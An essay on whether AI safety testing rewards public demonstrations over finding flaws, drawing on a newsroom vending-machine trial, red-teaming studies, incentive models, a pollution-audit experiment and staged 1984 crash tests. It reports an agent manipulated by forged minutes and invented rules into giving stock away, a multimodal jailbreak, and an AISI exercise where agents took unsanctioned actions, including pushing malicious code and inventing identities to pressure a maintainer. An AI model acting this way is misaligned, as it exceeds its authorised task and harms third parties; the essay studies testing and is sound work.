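# Does AI safety testing favor visible demonstrations over finding flaws?

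## What is being claimed, and the terms it needs

AI safety testing means running an AI system under chosen conditions to learn what harm it could do and whether its safeguards hold. AI developers test their own models, several governments have set up testing institutes, and there is a small industry of outside testers. All of them test partly to find flaws and partly to convince regulators, customers or the public. The claim is that trying to convince people draws effort away from finding flaws.

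### A vending machine in a newsroom

In November 2025 the AI company Anthropic let a version of its Claude model run a snack business in the offices of the Wall Street Journal. The agent, nicknamed Claudius, chose the stock, set the prices and haggled with customers in the newsroom's chat program. The Journal's *We Let AI Run Our Office Vending Machine* (2025) reports that Claudius kept to its rules with a handful of users. Then the paper gave nearly 70 journalists access. One of them spent more than 140 messages persuading Claudius that it was a Soviet machine from 1962, after which it announced a giveaway. Another cited an invented company rule, and Claudius cut all its prices to zero. It also bought a PlayStation 5 and a live fish, gave them away, and ended with a loss of more than $1,000. Anthropic then switched to a newer model and added a second agent as its chief executive. That arrangement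 lasted until a reporter produced forged board minutes, which both agents eventually accepted.

There is a good case that this was a search for flaws. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) reports that staff had been trying to trick Claudius for months and had begun to lose interest, so the company wanted hostile users in a setting it did not control. The head of its testing team told the Journal that everything that broke was something to fix.

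The case that the newsroom test was a show is about as strong. Anthropic had already seen many of the same problems in its own offices. An employee there claimed, with no evidence, that a whole department had voted a certain way, and Claudius declared another employee the elected chief executive. The forged minutes exploited a weakness Anthropic already knew about, though in a more elaborate way. The company had added no new defenses against manipulation before it gave the machine to journalists at a national newspaper. Neither account describes a fix that resulted from the weeks in the newsroom.

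It was probably both. We would need to know what Anthropic's testers would otherwise have done with the time, and what they changed afterwards, to say more.

### Evaluations and the people who run them

An AI safety evaluation is a test of what a model does, or of what people can do with it, that someone interprets as evidence about risk. *AI Safety Evaluations*, an explainer from the Georgetown University research center CSET, divides these evaluations into two kinds. Some look only at a model's outputs. A capability test checks whether the model can do a particular task, and a benchmark grades it on a fixed set of questions so that testers can compare models. Others look at effects on people and surrounding systems. An uplift study, for instance, compares how well volunteers do a task with and without the model.

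Nearly all of these tests measure a stand-in for the risk. To see whether a chatbot helps with a biological attack, for example, testers might time how long volunteers take to draft a plan, rather than carry out an attack. They then have to make a case to an audience about what the time means.

Red teaming means having people or programs attack a system to find its weaknesses. The name comes from war games in which red stood for the enemy, and computer security specialists borrowed it before AI developers did. CSET observes that in AI the term often means only typing prompts that get around a chatbot's restrictions, which leaves out theft of the model, poisoned training data and most of what a security specialist would try. Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025), in *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*, add that the exercise becomes a performance if nobody acts on the findings.

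Developers do much of this work themselves. Microsoft's red team dates from 2018 and had examined more than 100 generative AI products by October 2024. Britain has a government body for testing, the AI Security Institute (AISI). The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Under the radar* (2024) lists counterparts in France, Canada, Japan and Singapore, and describes a growing market for testing under contract to developers. Outside firms also publish results. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that OpenAI's model solved 63% of the easy challenges in one hacking test, compared with 14% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, and that neither solved any in the hardest class. Volunteers also take part. In August 2023, thousands of people signed up to attack eight language models at an event that the White House co-hosted at the hacker conference DEF CON.

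Outsiders learn about a developer's own tests of a model mostly from the system card, the document in which the developer reports them. OpenAI published the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* on September 3, 2026, and revised it six days later, adding among other things that an absence of observed failures does not establish that the model is reliable across settings. A system card is both a technical record and the developer's case to the public, so it is hard to tell from one why anyone ran the tests it reports.

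### Finding, measuring, convincing

This report distinguishes three kinds of testing by their purpose. Bug-finding is testing to discover unknown flaws so that someone can fix them. A demonstration is a test that its organizers run or present mainly to convince an audience of something the organizers already believe. A good deal of AI testing is measurement, which is testing to measure a property that somebody has already defined.

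In *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products*, Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues at Microsoft (2025) point out that a benchmark can only measure harms its makers had in mind, whereas a red team can find new ones. In one operation, they tested a model that reads both images and text. It usually refused typed illegal requests, but it often complied when the testers laid the same kind of instruction over a picture. A benchmark of typed questions would have missed this.

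*How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) quantifies this limitation. Its survey assigns 170 benchmarks to risks that researchers have already verified and monitor, 33 to risks they anticipate but do not yet understand well, and 2 to risks nobody foresaw. A benchmark has to fix its questions in advance, so a count of benchmarks was bound to skew toward known risks. The count doesn't show that the field neglects bug-finding, because it doesn't measure how testers spend the rest of their time.

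The sociologist of technology Harry Collins separates "showing", which aims to convince by having a technology pass particular tests before a particular audience, from "trying", which is pushing the technology to its limits. The purest cases of showing are spectacles. *Crash!* (Collins and Pinch, 2002) describes a 1984 train crash that a British electricity board staged to reassure the public about nuclear waste containers. *Put to the Test* (Marres and Stark, 2020) goes further and treats testing as a routine tool of marketing, government and politics.

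Most demonstrations are less dramatic than a train crash. For *‘Good’ Organisational Reasons for ‘Bad’ Software Testing*, Martin, Rooksby and colleagues spent 30 days in 2005 and 2006 observing a software firm with seven full-time employees. The firm ran automated checks on the individual pieces of its code. But in the last stretch before a release, much of the testing consisted of getting a new feature to work once under plausible conditions, and the tests that passed became demonstration material for customers. This was a sensible approach because the firm was always looking for its next customer.

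One test can also serve all three purposes. In July 2026 AISI ran a hacking exercise 122 times with seven models as a measurement, to compare a new simulated network with an old one. On July 28 its security monitoring flagged data leaving through an anonymity network. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), staff found that an agent had submitted malicious code to a real open-source project and invented false identities to press the project's maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused. Staff reviewed every run and found 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of the runs, including 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5. They had not designed the exercise to look for such actions. AISI then published an account of the episode and advised organizations to tighten their security. By late September it had a simulation designed to measure the same kind of behavior.

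This was not a demonstration by the definition above, because the organizers did not already believe what they found, and they changed their own procedures because of it. An outsider would have had trouble telling. Anthropic and OpenAI had disclosed incidents of their own a few days earlier, and Out-Law's *UK security body confirms ‘unprompted’ cyber attacks by AI agents* reports that some commentators suspected a stunt to show off powerful models. AISI had also switched off the developers' filters against hacking and left internet access open, conditions that members of the public do not get. This had been common practice in tests of maximum capability, though a skeptic could say it was done to produce a dramatic result.

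### Four claims inside one

The complaint that safety testing favors demonstrations is really four claims, and any of them could be false while the others hold:

1. Reward: demonstrations earn testers more money, attention or standing than bug-finding does.
2. Competition: demonstrations and bug-finding draw on the same limited resources.
3. Yield: the less visible methods prevent more harm for what they cost.
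4. Drift: over the years money, time and talent have in fact moved from bug-finding toward demonstration.

The worrying conclusion follows only if all four claims are true. For example, if demonstrations are rewarded more but also bring in their own funding, they don't draw anyone away from finding flaws. And if effort has shifted toward methods that prevent more harm, the shift is an improvement.

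The reward claim has a plausible mechanism. A machine that gives away a PlayStation is more legible than a small improvement in how a model handles ambiguous requests, meaning that officials, funders and journalists can more easily understand and judge what happened. Better evidence would be a comparison of the grants, promotions or press coverage that demonstrations and bug-finding of similar quality receive. The claim would be weaker if developers turned out to pay well for findings that never become public. Testers' complaints carry some weight, but people whose work goes unrewarded have more reason to complain.

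At the software firm, demonstrations clearly competed with the search for flaws. Final testing had to fit into whatever time remained between build and release, so each hour spent on demonstration material left one less for finding defects. Competition is harder to see at DEF CON, where most of the labor came from people who would not otherwise have been testing those models. CSET had doubts about the term "red teaming" but thought the event was a good way to teach the public why AI needs better testing, and a public that cares may pay for more of it. Comparing a team's budgets and staff hours before and after it takes on public events would help to test the claim. A drop in internal testing would support it, while steady or increased testing would count against it, at least for that team.

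### Yield, and a grid

The yield of a testing method is the harm it prevents for a given cost. Counting flaws is a poor way to measure it, because one serious flaw that users meet every day can do more harm than fifty minor ones. Bullwinkel and colleagues say that harmful content is probably worse when an ordinary user triggers it by accident than when an attacker works to extract it, but that most research assumes an attacker. Their team only identifies risks and other teams at Microsoft fix them, so a finding prevents no harm until someone acts on it. A demonstration that uncovers nothing new may therefore still have a high yield, if public embarrassment makes a company fix a flaw it had known about and ignored.

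Visibility and yield are therefore separate questions, and the grid below keeps them apart. The examples are invented.

| | High yield | Low yield |
|---|---|---|
| **Visible** | A shop offers prizes to anyone who can break its chatbot. An entrant finds that a mistyped order number brings up a stranger's address, and the shop closes the hole that week. | A company's staff trick a chatbot into insulting a legislator on stage. The trick is a year old, and no one changes the product. |
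| **Unseen** | Two engineers spend a month feeding ordinary doctors' notes to a hospital's summarizing tool. It drops a drug allergy about once in 400 notes, and they fix it before launch. | A contractor puts the same 5,000 questions to every new version of a model and files the score. The questions leaked into the training data long ago. |

The complaint about demonstrations assumes that most visible testing sits in the top right cell and most unseen testing in the bottom left, which may be true. But outsiders tend to hear about unseen testing when it has found something, through an engineer's story or a published case study. They rarely hear about cases like the contractor with the 5,000 questions. Unseen testing may therefore look better to outsiders than it is, an advantage visible testing lacks because outsiders also see its failures.

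Visibility is also separate from purpose. The shop's contest is a public search for bugs, while a company that privately shows a minister a result it settled months ago is giving a demonstration.

Good evidence on yield would come from running two methods on the same system with the same budget, weighting the flaws each finds by severity and frequency, and checking which flaws were fixed. The claim would gain support if the less visible method did better. It would lose support if public contests repeatedly caught serious flaws in systems that private testers had passed, or if developers fixed known flaws only after a public demonstration.

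### What it would take to show drift

Drift is the hardest of the four to document because it requires several years of figures, sorted by purpose. Bullwinkel and colleagues come close by charting the percentages of their operations that looked for security holes and for harmful content each year from 2021 to 2024. The share for harmful content grew. But these categories describe the kind of flaw, not the operation's purpose, and either kind of operation could be bug-finding.

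Counting published tests does not solve the problem. AISI's *AI Safety Institute approach to evaluations* explains that the institute keeps the details of its methods confidential to prevent gaming, and publishes only some of its results. A yearly count of its public posts would therefore measure its publishing habits.

It is also unclear what should count as movement. Testing as a whole has grown, and *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes evaluations of model capabilities as almost ubiquitous but of greatly varying rigor. In a growing field, bug-finding can lose share even as more people do it. Records of staff or budgets moving from bug-finding to demonstration work would directly support the claim of drift. A falling share alone would support it only weakly, and a steady share, with new money funding the demonstrations, would count against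 it.

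## What models of incentives predict, and a field experiment on auditors

Direct records of drift are scarce, so this section asks whether testers' incentives make it likely. Economists have long studied people in a similar position to AI testers, such as teachers whose students sit a state exam and auditors whose clients pay them. Their models show when rewards would pull testers away from finding bugs. A randomized trial with pollution auditors in India provides evidence of how much rewards change what testers report.

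### Ten days of a test team's time

*Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) begins with a dispute over whether to pay teachers according to their students' test scores. Some reformers wanted to do this. Opponents replied that teachers would drill the basic skills on the exam and neglect curiosity, creative thinking and writing. The standard economic model of incentive pay couldn't represent this objection, because the worker in it had only one task, so more pay for performance just meant more work.

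Holmstrom and Milgrom gave the worker several tasks. With two, the worker chooses an amount of effort for each, t₁ and t₂. This effort has a personal cost C(t₁, t₂) to the worker and a value B(t₁, t₂) to the employer. The employer sees only a noisy measure of the effort, and pays a fixed wage plus a bonus at rate α for each unit of measured performance. The worker adds effort to a task until a little more would cost as much as it earns:

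αᵢ = Cᵢ(t) for each task i

Here Cᵢ is the cost of a little more effort on task i.

Suppose an AI company's test team has ten working days before a release. Task 1 is to prepare a demonstration for officials, and task 2 is to search for unknown flaws. The company can judge how the demonstration went. But it can't tell a careful search that found nothing from a lazy one, so it can't pay a bonus for searching, and α₂ is zero. On a flat salary the team doesn't mind how it divides the time. Its manager asks for four days on the demonstration and six on the search, and the team agrees. (The model allows for people who like their work up to a point, so a flat salary still buys some effort.)

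Now the company adds a bonus for demonstration work. If a day of either task is equally tiring, the team's total fatigue depends only on t₁ + t₂, so it will spend all ten days on the demonstration, however small the bonus. The team will do some of both tasks only if α₁ = α₂. Since α₂ is zero, the company must also set the demonstration bonus, α₁, to zero if it wants any searching done.

Holmstrom and Milgrom prove a version of this for home remodeling. A builder's punctuality is easy to measure, while care and helpful advice are not. If the job is worthless without care, the homeowner does best to pay a fixed price with no bonus for finishing on time, even when the builder doesn't mind risk.

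Most real teams would react less sharply. Someone who enjoys hunting for bugs might give up part of that time for a bonus, but not all of it. The model captures this with C₁₂, which measures how much an extra day on the demonstration raises the cost of an extra day of searching. If C₁₂ is positive, the two tasks compete. Dividing it by C₂₂, the rate at which searching gets more costly as the team does more of it, gives the number of search days the team drops for each demonstration day it adds. The best bonus for demonstrations is then:

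α₁ = (B₁ − B₂ · C₁₂/C₂₂) / (1 + r σ₁² (C₁₁ − C₁₂²/C₂₂))

B₁ and B₂ are the values to the company of one more day on each task. The numerator is the value of another day of demonstrations minus the value of the searching it displaces. The denominator discounts for risk. It grows with the team's dislike of risk (r) and the noise in the measure (σ₁²), and equals one when the measure has no noise.

Suppose a demonstration day is worth $3,000 to the company, a search day is worth $5,000, and the measure is perfect. The table shows the best bonus and how the search changes if the team goes from four demonstration days to six. Any total above ten days is overtime.

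| Search days lost per added demonstration day | Search days left, from six | Best bonus per demonstration day |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | −$2,000 |
| ½ | 5 | $500 |
| 0 | 6 | $3,000 |
| −½ (the demonstration helps the search) | 7 | $5,500 |

In the top row, the company should charge the team for giving demonstrations. In the bottom row, it should reward demonstrations at more than their own value, perhaps because the engineers reuse equipment they built for them. Whether demonstrations compete with finding flaws therefore depends on the sign and size of one number, which will vary from place to place. The small software firm that Martin and colleagues observed was probably near the top of the table, and the DEF CON volunteers near the third row.

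The model also suggests two remedies for an employer who can't measure a task. The employer can weaken the rewards for competing tasks, or split the jobs. Holmstrom and Milgrom find that the employer should give one worker the tasks that are easiest to measure, with strong bonuses, and give another worker the rest. An AI company could have one team for demonstrations and another for finding flaws. This would protect the time spent finding flaws, but whoever divides the budget between the teams may also favor results that are easy to judge.

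I think the main limit on using this model here is that it concerns measurability, and testers can produce measurable things other than demonstrations. Benchmark scores are just as easy to pay for, as are bug counts, however trivial the bugs. The model predicts that effort will move toward whatever the payer can measure. It predicts a shift toward demonstrations in particular only if funders and managers find them easiest to judge, and that assumption is close to the reward claim itself.

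Holmstrom and Milgrom offer mostly indirect evidence. Studies of electronics firms found that companies tended to use their own salespeople instead of independent agents where it was hard to measure how much each person sold. That fits the theory, in which employees get weaker bonuses than contractors do. It suggests that firms write contracts as if they feared losing effort on work they couldn't measure, but the studies didn't measure whether effort shifted. Holmstrom and Milgrom also include an anecdote about a teacher in Greenville, South Carolina, who in 1989 gave students the answers to a statewide test to improve her own performance rating.

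### Misleading a buyer without lying

The multitask model treats a demonstration as time spent and leaves out how the organizers design it. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) covers design with a model in which an interested party chooses which test to run but must report the result truthfully. In the paper's example, a prosecutor picks the investigation and a judge decides whether to convict. A branch of the military is in the prosecutor's position when it tests a vehicle it already wants to buy.

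Their numbers also work for a seller and a buyer. Out of 100 products, 30 are safe. The buyer can't tell which, and approves a product only if it is at least 50% likely to be safe. Without a test the buyer approves nothing. With a perfect test the buyer approves 30. But the seller wants as many approvals as possible, and designs a test that passes every safe product and three in seven of the unsafe ones:

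| | Safe | Unsafe | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass | 30 | 30 | 60 |
| Fail | 0 | 40 | 40 |

Half of the products that pass are safe, which is just enough for the buyer to approve them. The seller gets approval 60% of the time, twice as often as with a perfect test.

The figure of three in seven comes from Bayes' rule. If the test passes a share q of the unsafe products, the buyer's confidence that a product is safe after a pass is 0.3 / (0.3 + 0.7q), which is at least 0.5 as long as q is no more than 3/7. With a larger q, a pass no longer persuades the buyer, and with a smaller one, the seller loses approvals it could have had. The seller therefore chooses 3/7, so a pass gives the buyer only just enough confidence to approve. The seller also never wants a safe product to fail, so a failure proves that the product is unsafe.

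The test doesn't help the buyer, even though nobody has lied and the buyer knows exactly how it works. A buyer who rejects all 100 products is right about 70 of them. A buyer who follows the seller's test is also right about 70, correctly approving 30 and correctly rejecting 40. With a perfect test, the buyer would be right about all 100.

The problem is worse if the buyer doesn't know how the test was designed. If the buyer assumes that it catches nine in ten unsafe products, they will take a pass to mean that the product is 81% likely to be safe (30 out of 37). The true figure is still 50%, so the buyer is badly misled even though the seller has reported every result accurately.

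A more demanding buyer gets a better test. If the buyer approves only when at least 75% confident that a product is safe, the seller can let through just one in seven of the unsafe products, and approvals fall to 40, of which 30 are safe. How much a demonstration reveals thus depends partly on how hard its audience is to convince, which is a point in favor of demonstrations, or at least against getting rid of them.

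The same arithmetic applies in reverse to people who want to raise an alarm. Suppose 30% of AI models are dangerous, and an official will restrict a model only if it is at least 50% likely to be dangerous. A campaigner who wants as many restrictions as possible would design a test that flags every dangerous model and three in seven of the harmless ones.

This all assumes that the interested party can't hide or change a result. Kamenica and Gentzkow think this is reasonable for drug trials, which researchers have to register before enrolling anyone, and for free trial versions of software, where customers see the result for themselves. Another example is a tobacco company that commissions an outside study and would find it costly to suppress the findings. They also prove that a weaker honesty rule wouldn't help the seller, so 60% is the most the seller can achieve.

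*Persuasion via Weak Institutions* relaxes the assumption. In one of its examples, a central bank reports on the economy to a firm deciding how much to invest. With some probability the country's leader controls the report, and the firm can't tell whether that is the case. In the product example, suppose the seller can secretly turn one report in five into a pass. The test itself then has to be tougher, passing only two in seven of the unsafe products, or the buyer will stop trusting a pass. If the seller can doctor more than three reports in seven, the buyer won't trust a pass however tough the test is. A seller may therefore want a tester with a reputation for independence, because buyers would otherwise give good results little weight.

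In the persuasion model, testing is free and nobody repairs the products that fail. The model therefore covers only testing done as a demonstration, and leaves open whether demonstrations reduce bug-finding.

### Checkable paperwork

The accounting scholar Michael Power makes a rival prediction in *The Audit Society: Rituals of Verification* (1999). He argues that auditing spread because of political demands for accountability and control, and that these demands fit poorly with what audits can do. Organizations formalized their work so that auditors could check it. A summary by the London School of Economics, where Power is a professor, describes organizations adopting numerical measures of performance to make themselves "auditable".

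On this view, pressure on AI companies to prove that their models are safe would produce logs, templates and signed forms, which an inspector can confirm exist. People can fill these in without impressing anyone or finding a flaw, so this work is separate from both demonstrations and searches for flaws. The contractor with the 5,000 leaked questions is doing this kind of work.

Power's prediction matters for the evidence on drift because paperwork also takes time. If testers now spend fewer hours looking for unknown flaws than they used to, demonstrations are only one possible cause. We would have to see what testers do with those hours instead. Time spent on public events and press material would suggest demonstrations, while time spent on standard reports that hardly anyone opens would support Power's explanation.

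Paperwork can also be useful, because the next engineer can see from a good log what nobody has tried yet. Power (2021), in *Modelling the microfoundations of the audit society*, offers a theory of how audit trails lead people to keep producing more of them, but notes that auditing can add value as well as subvert it. Power (2024), in *Twenty-five years of the audit society*, presents this theory as an answer to critics of the original thesis. The theory is about how institutions change, and doesn't estimate how many hours paperwork takes from other work.

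### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

The Indian state of Gujarat had a system much like the one Power describes. From 1996, its High Court required highly polluting plants to file a yearly environmental audit by an auditor they hired and paid themselves. The safeguards were strict on paper. An audit firm could serve the same plant for at most three years in a row, for instance, and could lose its license for false reports. But the regulator thought the reports were useless and gave them only a cursory review. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, which was often less than the cost of taking the measurements.

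*Truth-telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year trial of a different system, run with the regulator at 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat. The researchers randomly assigned about half of the plants to the new rules and left the rest under the old ones.

| | Old rules | New rules |
|---|---|---|
| Who chose the auditor | The plant | The researchers, at random |
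| Who paid | The plant | A central pool |
| Fee | About 24,000 rupees on average | 45,000 rupees, fixed in advance |
| Back-checks | Once, late in the trial, without warning the auditors | A random 20% of readings throughout |
| Pay for accuracy | None | In the second year |

In a back-check, staff from an engineering college visited the plant unannounced and measured the same pollutants at the same places, usually within a couple of weeks of the auditor's visit. In the second year, the researchers used these checks to set the auditors' pay. The more accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

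Under the old rules, auditors falsely reported 29% of readings as within the legal limit. For airborne particles, they reported 73% of plants in a narrow band just below the limit, while the back-checks found only 19% there and 59% above the limit. A plant that narrowly complies attracts little attention, and making up a reading costs less than taking one.

The new rules cut false reports of compliance by about 80%. Audit firms that worked under both systems at once reported more violations at the plants with the new rules, so it's unlikely that the reform simply attracted more honest auditors. Some false reporting continued, as auditors under the new rules still placed 39% of plants in the band just below the particle limit, compared with 14% in the back-checks.

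Plants under the new rules responded by polluting less. About six months after the last audits, their average pollution was lower by 0.21 standard deviations, about a fifth of the typical spread between readings. *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a case study by J-PAL, the research network that supported the work, reports a 28% reduction. Most of the reduction was in water pollution, and it came from the dirtiest plants. The share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed. The estimate of 0.21 depends partly on a few extreme readings, and it fell to 0.11 when the researchers capped the top 1%. They had other evidence that the extreme readings were real, but I would still trust the direction of the effect more than its exact size.

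Only the worst polluters cleaned up, probably because plants slightly over the limit had little to fear from an honest auditor. The regulator issued a closure warning or cut off electricity in under 10% of cases where a plant exceeded the limit by less than half, compared with over 70% where a plant was at more than ten times the limit.

The researchers introduced the changes as a package, so the trial can't show which of them mattered most. They argue that the parts depend on one another. An auditor with higher pay and no back-checks could take the money without reporting more accurately, and an auditor who faced back-checks but still depended on the plant for next year's contract would gain from a reputation for leniency. The pollution that auditors reported jumped when accuracy pay began, which is some separate evidence for that change, but the comparison was not randomized.

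Gujarat adopted random assignment across the state in 2015. According to J-PAL, software now picks the auditors, and the plants pay a fixed price. In August 2025 the national government issued audit rules that also assign auditors at random. Law and Other Things' *The Environment Audit Rules, 2025*, an analysis by two law students, points out that a government officer's report overrides an auditor's when the two conflict, and that the rules don't require anyone to publish the audits.

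The trial is strong evidence that testers respond to who hires them and what they are paid for. It also shows that unglamorous checking can prevent harm. Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimate benefits of $7,300 per plant against costs of $1,300. But the auditors were measuring known pollutants. The trial did not compare demonstrations with finding flaws, so it can't show whether either displaces the other.

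### What carries over to AI evaluators

The conflict of interest is the part of the Gujarat experiment that applies most easily to AI testing. An evaluation firm hired by AI developers has a reason to avoid a reputation for harshness, just as Gujarat's auditors did. Judging how independent today's evaluators are in practice requires reading their published reports.

AI evaluators also depend on developers for access. The law in Gujarat gave pollution auditors access to the plants they inspected, but an outside evaluator can't test an unreleased model unless the developer allows it. An evaluator funded by a government grant wouldn't need the developer's money but would still need its permission. A reform like Gujarat's would therefore have to cover access as well as pay, for example by requiring developers to give access to whichever evaluator a third party assigned.

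Back-checks would carry over well to measurement. A second team can ask the same version of a model the same questions as many times as it likes, which is easier than retesting a chimney ten days later. Back-checks would work less well for bug-finding, because nobody has a list of the unknown flaws to check a team's work against. If one team searches for three weeks and reports nothing, and another team then finds a flaw, the first team may have been lazy or just unlucky.

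Under the multitask model, accuracy pay could even make this worse. An evaluator who earned a bonus for precise answers to a fixed list of questions would have less reason to look beyond the list. Gujarat's auditors also had to advise plants on controlling their pollution, which is closer to open-ended work. The trial mainly measured the accuracy of the readings and the level of pollution, so we don't know whether the advice got better or worse.

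Duflo and colleagues mention a theoretical scheme in which whoever commissions an audit secretly changes what is being inspected, then checks whether the auditor reports the change. Similarly, an AI developer or regulator could plant flaws in a copy of a model and reward the evaluators who find them. This would make some of the searching measurable, although evaluators might get good at finding the sort of flaw that people plant.

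The direction of the bias may also differ. Gujarat's auditors could please their clients only by reporting less pollution. An AI evaluator may have a client who wants a clean result and also an audience of journalists and campaigners who are more interested in an alarming one. Paying evaluators from a central pool would weaken the incentive to please the client, but not the incentive to interest that audience.

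The persuasion model's assumption of honest reporting holds only in part. A developer or campaigner can run twenty tests and publish only the most favorable result, which will still be true. Registering tests in advance, as drug researchers do, would bring AI testing closer to the model. The buyer in the model also knows how the test works. This is harder to arrange for AI because testers such as AISI keep the details of their methods confidential, so their audience has to rely on their reputation.

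Scale is another difference. More than 30 audit firms took part in Gujarat each year, but only a few companies build the most capable AI models, and an evaluator may need months to learn one company's systems. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments when an auditor has to learn about a complicated client. They add that a concentrated market can make auditors care more about their reputations, but that recent American experience suggests reputation is not enough without oversight.

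Finally, Gujarat's plants had reason to fear an honest report, because the regulator had cut off electricity or water to about one in ten of them in the year before the trial. If no regulator can act on an accurate evaluation of an AI model, the evaluation will prevent less harm unless customers or the developer's managers act on it.

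## Engineering trials held before an audience

Gujarat's auditors wrote for a regulator, and the public rarely saw their work. Engineers sometimes have to convince the public directly. In 1984, two teams tried to do this by staging crashes on camera. The British electricity board staged the train crash mentioned earlier, and the US government staged a crash hoping to show that a new jet fuel was less likely to burn. Both teams left technical records, so we can compare what the audience saw with what the engineers learned.

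### A hundred tests and a train

The Central Electricity Generating Board (CEGB) moved spent nuclear fuel around Britain by rail, in thick steel containers called flasks. It had made more than 7,000 journeys without an accident that released radioactivity, but people were still worried. *The Central Electricity Generating Board Flask Test Project* (1986), the engineers' own account by Blythe, Hart and colleagues, describes complaints that the CEGB used only scale models to prove its flasks were safe, and that the official impact test was much slower than a real train crash.

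That official test, set by the International Atomic Energy Agency, was a nine-meter drop onto a target that doesn't give way. Flasks weighed 48 tonnes or more, and the CEGB considered full-size tests impractical and far too expensive. In 1981 it began a program to find out whether the models and the drop test could be trusted. The program took four years and cost about £4 million (Tso, Vince and Young, 2007, *Smash Hit! Magnox Lesson for Today*).

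The engineers ran over a hundred tests on parts, models and other test pieces. They dropped flasks at an eighth, a quarter, half and full size to see whether tests on small flasks predict what happens to large ones. Ideally, a quarter-scale flask dropped from the same height as a full-size one ends up with dents a quarter as deep. The solid flasks used for Magnox reactors, the type the program concentrated on, mostly behaved this way.

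There were exceptions. When welded plates buckled or tore, small models deformed less than expected for their size, so they made the full-size structure look stronger than it was. Gaps between the lid and body also scaled poorly. Bolts with a drain hole down the middle broke after stretching less than the engineers expected. This work resembled bug-finding, though most of the flaws it found were in the testing method rather than the flask.

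Other tests dealt with real accidents. The engineers dropped model flasks onto rock, concrete and brick, crashed quarter-scale trains into them, and surveyed 1,535 km of flask routes. They concluded that a high-speed train collision was the worst accident, considering both likelihood and severity. They estimated that a collision as severe as the one they later staged would happen about once in 75,000 years.

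On July 17, 1984, the CEGB ran a train into a full-size flask at 100 mph, before 2,000 spectators and a live national television audience. The engineers had laid the flask at the angle they calculated was most vulnerable, so that the locomotive's wheels and tow hook would do the most damage to the lid bolts. According to Garside's *Operation Smash Hit!*, an article for Britain's National Railway Museum, the train weighed 239 tons and was almost completely destroyed. The flask flew about 55 meters and stayed sealed. Its internal pressure fell from 0.69 to 0.688 megapascals, a drop the gauge could barely detect.

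### Why the crash was gentler than the drop

The train crash looked far more violent than the official test, but the peak force on the flask was less than half as great. The engineers had dropped a full-size flask that March, which allows a direct comparison:

| | Nine-meter drop | Train crash |
|---|---|---|
| Speed at impact | About 30 mph | 100 mph |
| Energy of the moving object | About 4 megajoules | About 240 megajoules |
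| What hit the flask | A rigid target | A locomotive that crumpled |
| Peak force on the flask | 75 meganewtons | 29 meganewtons |

(The speed of the drop and the two energies follow from the weights and heights. A force of 75 meganewtons is about the weight of 7,600 tonnes.)

A flask that lands on a rigid target absorbs nearly all the energy itself by crushing a little of its own metal. It stops almost at once, so the force is very large. The train had more than fifty times as much energy, but much of that went into crumpling the locomotive and carriages and pushing the wreckage down the track. The locomotive gave way before it could press on the flask as hard as the rigid target had. The engineers expected the collision to last about 200 milliseconds, compared with about 25 for the main impact in a typical drop.

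They also knew beforehand that the crash would probably be the milder test, because their accident studies had found that real collisions were extremely unlikely to damage a flask as much as the drop did. The CEGB staged the crash anyway because people wanted to see one. Collins and Pinch quote its chairman, Sir Walter Marshall, telling the cameras afterwards that the public had refused to take the experts' word and had said, "we want to see you actually do it".

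The crash answered the public's questions about full-size flasks and fast trains, though reassuring people with the easier test may seem slightly dishonest. Another drop would have been harder on the flask but less convincing, because people doubted that a 30 mph drop had much to do with a 100 mph train. The drop wasn't secret, either. Tso and colleagues say one of its purposes was to show the public that the flask could pass, but people remember the train crash.

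The crash tested only one kind of accident, but the official rules also required flasks to survive fire and immersion. Of 77 bridges the engineers visited along the routes, 55 were higher than nine meters, and the highest was 50 meters. The engineers calculated that a fall of more than 20 meters onto rock would happen about once in 100 million years, but television viewers could not check that figure.

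### The airliner that caught fire

Airline passengers sometimes survive a crash and then die in the fire. When the fuel tanks break open, rushing air turns the fuel into a fine mist, which ignites much more easily than the liquid. The National Research Council's *Aviation Fuels with Improved Fire Safety* (1997) describes FM-9, an additive meant to prevent this. Its long molecules stay coiled while the fuel flows normally, but uncoil and interact when something tears the fuel apart, which stops mist from forming. The treated fuel, called antimisting kerosene, was too thick for the engines, so each engine needed a device called a degrader to undo the effect just before the fuel went in.

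The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) and NASA decided to fill an old Boeing 720 with this fuel and crash it by remote control in the California desert. They called the event the Controlled Impact Demonstration. The day before the crash, an Associated Press story in the Wisconsin State Journal, *U.S. to crash jet to test fuel additive* (1984), described officials as "hoping to prove" that the additive worked. It also reported that airlines feared the government was rushing to make them use it.

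Researchers planned the test carefully. They reviewed 933 accidents and based their plan partly on the 175 survivable ones, according to the Federal Aviation Administration's *Summary Report--Full-Scale Transport Controlled Impact Demonstration Program* (1987). The plane would touch down with its wheels up, at about 170 mph, pointing straight ahead. Steel blades in the ground would cut open the fuel tanks in the wings, and gravel and landing lights would provide sparks. Crews made 14 test flights with pilots aboard and practiced the approach 69 times.

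On December 1, 1984, the plane drifted to the right during its final descent. The pilot, flying it from a cockpit on the ground, tried to line it up again. The plane hit the ground with its nose about 13 degrees to the left and turned further as it slid. One of the blades went into an engine, which caught fire a tenth of a second later. The blade also cut lines carrying oil, hydraulic fluid and fuel that had already been through the degrader. Fuel from the torn wing poured out beside the burning engine. Other blades cut into the body of the plane and let burning fuel inside.

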